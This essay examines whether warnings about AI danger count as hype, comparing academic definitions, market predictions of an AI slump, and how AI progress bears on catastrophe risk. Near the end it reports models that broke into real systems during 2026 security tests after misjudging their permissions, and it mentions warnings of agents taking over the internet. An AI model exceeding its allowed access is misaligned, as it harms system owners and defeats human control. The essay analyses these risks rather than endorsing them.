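Scholars define hype differently, so whether warnings of danger count as hype depends on the definition. *How media hype affects our physics teaching* (2023), a study of quantum computing, defines it as optimistic coverage of an emerging technology, designed to create excitement. That covers everything from uncertain but well-founded predictions to scientific absurdities, so some hype is harmless. A warning of extinction isn't optimistic, so this definition excludes it even if it is wildly exaggerated, and critics need a separate word for it, such as "criti-hype".

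*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) drops the requirement that hype be optimistic and counts as hype any claim about what an AI system is or can do that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Empirical support has to come from reproducible research whose results hold outside the original experiment, and theoretical support has to be a proof from statistics or mathematics. The definition does not depend on what the speaker believes, so a sincere person can spread hype.

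Anthropic's claim that Claude Mythos Preview could build exploits mostly passes Thais's test, because outsiders measured the ability too. Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents taking over the internet fails, because nobody has demonstrated such a takeover or proved that one is coming. A confident assurance that AI could never do it would also fail. A physicist who warned of a uranium bomb in 1939 would probably have failed too, since nobody had built one or shown on paper that it had to work. Thais's definition helps us judge how much evidence a speaker had, but not whether the speaker was right. Someone who says only that current tests can't rule out a danger could easily pass, because that claim is about the tests.

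Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) goes furthest, arguing in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that extinction warnings are part of the hype about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that could do any intellectual task a human can. Ordinary hype soon runs into disappointment, but AGI attracts what Belsunces Gonçalves calls "deep hype", which can keep investors excited for decades because it promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time and so can hardly be checked. On this account, tales of salvation and apocalypse both make AGI seem urgent and unavoidable, and make its developers look like humanity's guardians.

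| Source | What counts as hype | Can a sincere warning count? |
|---|---|---|
| *How media hype affects our physics teaching* | Optimistic coverage meant to excite people | No, because it isn't optimistic |
| Thais | Claims about AI's abilities without proper support | Yes, if it asserts an unsupported ability |
| Belsunces Gonçalves | Vast long-term promises that hardly anyone can check | Yes, if it concerns AGI and the distant future |

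Belsunces Gonçalves is right that an undated warning protects the speaker. But an accurate warning about a danger fifty years away also couldn't be checked today, so the idea of deep hype can't distinguish true warnings from false ones. The article also assumes that AGI is technically infeasible, which is the main point in dispute.

One of the article's examples fits its argument badly. Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI an "ever-receding technological horizon", but notes that in 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028. In November 2026 Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). "Minimal AGI" may be an easier target than the one Legg had in mind in 2011, but his forecast date has hardly changed in fifteen years.

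### Dangers that do not arrive

Promises and warnings about AI often start from the same claim. If a company says its model can do the work of a skilled biologist, it can go on to promise new medicines or warn of new diseases. A drug company that buys the model will find out within a year or two whether it helps. The warning is harder to test, because if no new disease appears, outsiders can't tell whether precautions prevented it (the preparedness paradox), whether it will come later, or whether the model could never have designed one.

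Promises, too, can be late rather than wrong. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, almost thirty years after Simon and Newell's deadline. But funders had set their budgets by the earlier date, so the promise failed when they were relying on it. Warnings also bind the people who make them less than promises do. They mostly create work for others, such as legislators and software maintainers, and investors don't ask for their money back when a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen.

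Danger claims may also outlast product promises because they can be very broad, as with the warning that AI could end humanity. Ruef and Markard distinguished in 2010 between expectations about a particular project, a whole field, and a technology's role in society, and found that the broadest usually last longest. Belsunces Gonçalves, citing *Comparing technological hype cycles* by van Lente, Spitters and Peine, adds that technologies with vague uses support more varied expectations, which makes it easier to replace a promise that fails.

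If AI products disappointed people for several years, buyers would lower their estimates of what AI can do, and warnings about extremely capable AI would seem less credible. AI companies would also have less money for safety research. But warnings about unreliable AI would gain support, because most of the disappointments would be failures those warnings had described. People could also still download the open-weight models that can attack a browser.

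Fast progress would help companies that sell AI, because their products would start doing what the companies had promised. It would also make warnings about powerful AI more believable. But companies would release more models, and each one that caused no catastrophe would strengthen Kevin Roose's point that AI systems keep coming out and the world hasn't ended. The public could therefore become more convinced that AI is powerful but less convinced that it is dangerous.

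### The slump that people expected in 2024

Several people announced the end of the AI boom within a few weeks of one another. Meadway (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t Actually That Amazing*, wrote that the seven biggest American technology companies lost a combined $800 billion in value at the start of August 2024, and blamed fears of a recession and a growing sense that investors had overrated AI. Goldman (2024), in *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal*, thought the fall would be painful but "not a bad thing". BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024) reported that on 21 August Gartner placed generative AI past its peak and heading into the trough of disillusionment.

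In June 2024, Gartner listed most generative AI technologies as at the peak of the hype cycle or still rising towards it, and put most of them two to five years away from full productivity, according to an article from the University of South Australia (2024). On that timetable, most would become fully productive between mid-2026 and mid-2029.

AI investment continued in 2025, though people were still arguing in October about whether an AI winter was coming. That month, Bill Briggs, Deloitte's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2025) that he didn't expect a repeat of the dotcom bust. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon spent about $410 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025. They were on course to spend $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026).

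AI's abilities didn't level off either. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). It fulfilled Simon and Newell's prediction about an important new theorem more than half a century late.

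However, Gartner was predicting disappointment among businesses, which can happen while the technology improves. Three days before the proof came out, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), which tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. A manager who had bought AI to replace analysts could have been disappointed in the same week that mathematicians were astonished, and Gartner's chart can't show both reactions because it has only one line for expectations.

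Heavy spending doesn't show that the buyers are satisfied. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) compares the boom with earlier excitement over railways, electricity and the internet. Many people who bought British railway shares in the 1840s lost their money even though the trains ran. Investors could lose just as badly on AI even if they are right about what it can do. Their opinions also change far faster than the technology. Fortune reported that Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week of listing but were about 45 percent above it by 4 December.

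A boom or a crash in AI shares is therefore weak evidence about whether the warnings are right, though many people would probably treat a crash as strong evidence against them.

### From power to catastrophe

A warning about powerful AI combines a claim that AI will become very capable with a claim that this will lead to disaster. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI will reach a dangerous level of ability by 2030, and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if it does. The chance of catastrophe by that route is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percent. If AI then reaches that level, the listener's estimate should rise to 10 percent.

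A sceptic who agreed about the 20 percent but put the chance of catastrophe at only 0.1 percent would raise their overall estimate from 0.02 percent to 0.1 percent. Both should now be five times as worried, but they still disagree by a factor of a hundred, because AI's progress has settled only the question they agreed about.

Settling the disagreement would require evidence about how capable systems behave and how well people can control them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis provides very little of that evidence. Alpöge released it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so mathematicians could accept the result without trusting Claude. Few of the jobs companies want AI to do have such a check. The models that broke into real systems during security tests in 2026 are more relevant, because they had misjudged what they were allowed to do and no automatic check stopped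 them.

METR's reviewers thought the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one. If they were right, that reason will disappear as the models improve, and Anthropic will need better evidence that its safeguards work.
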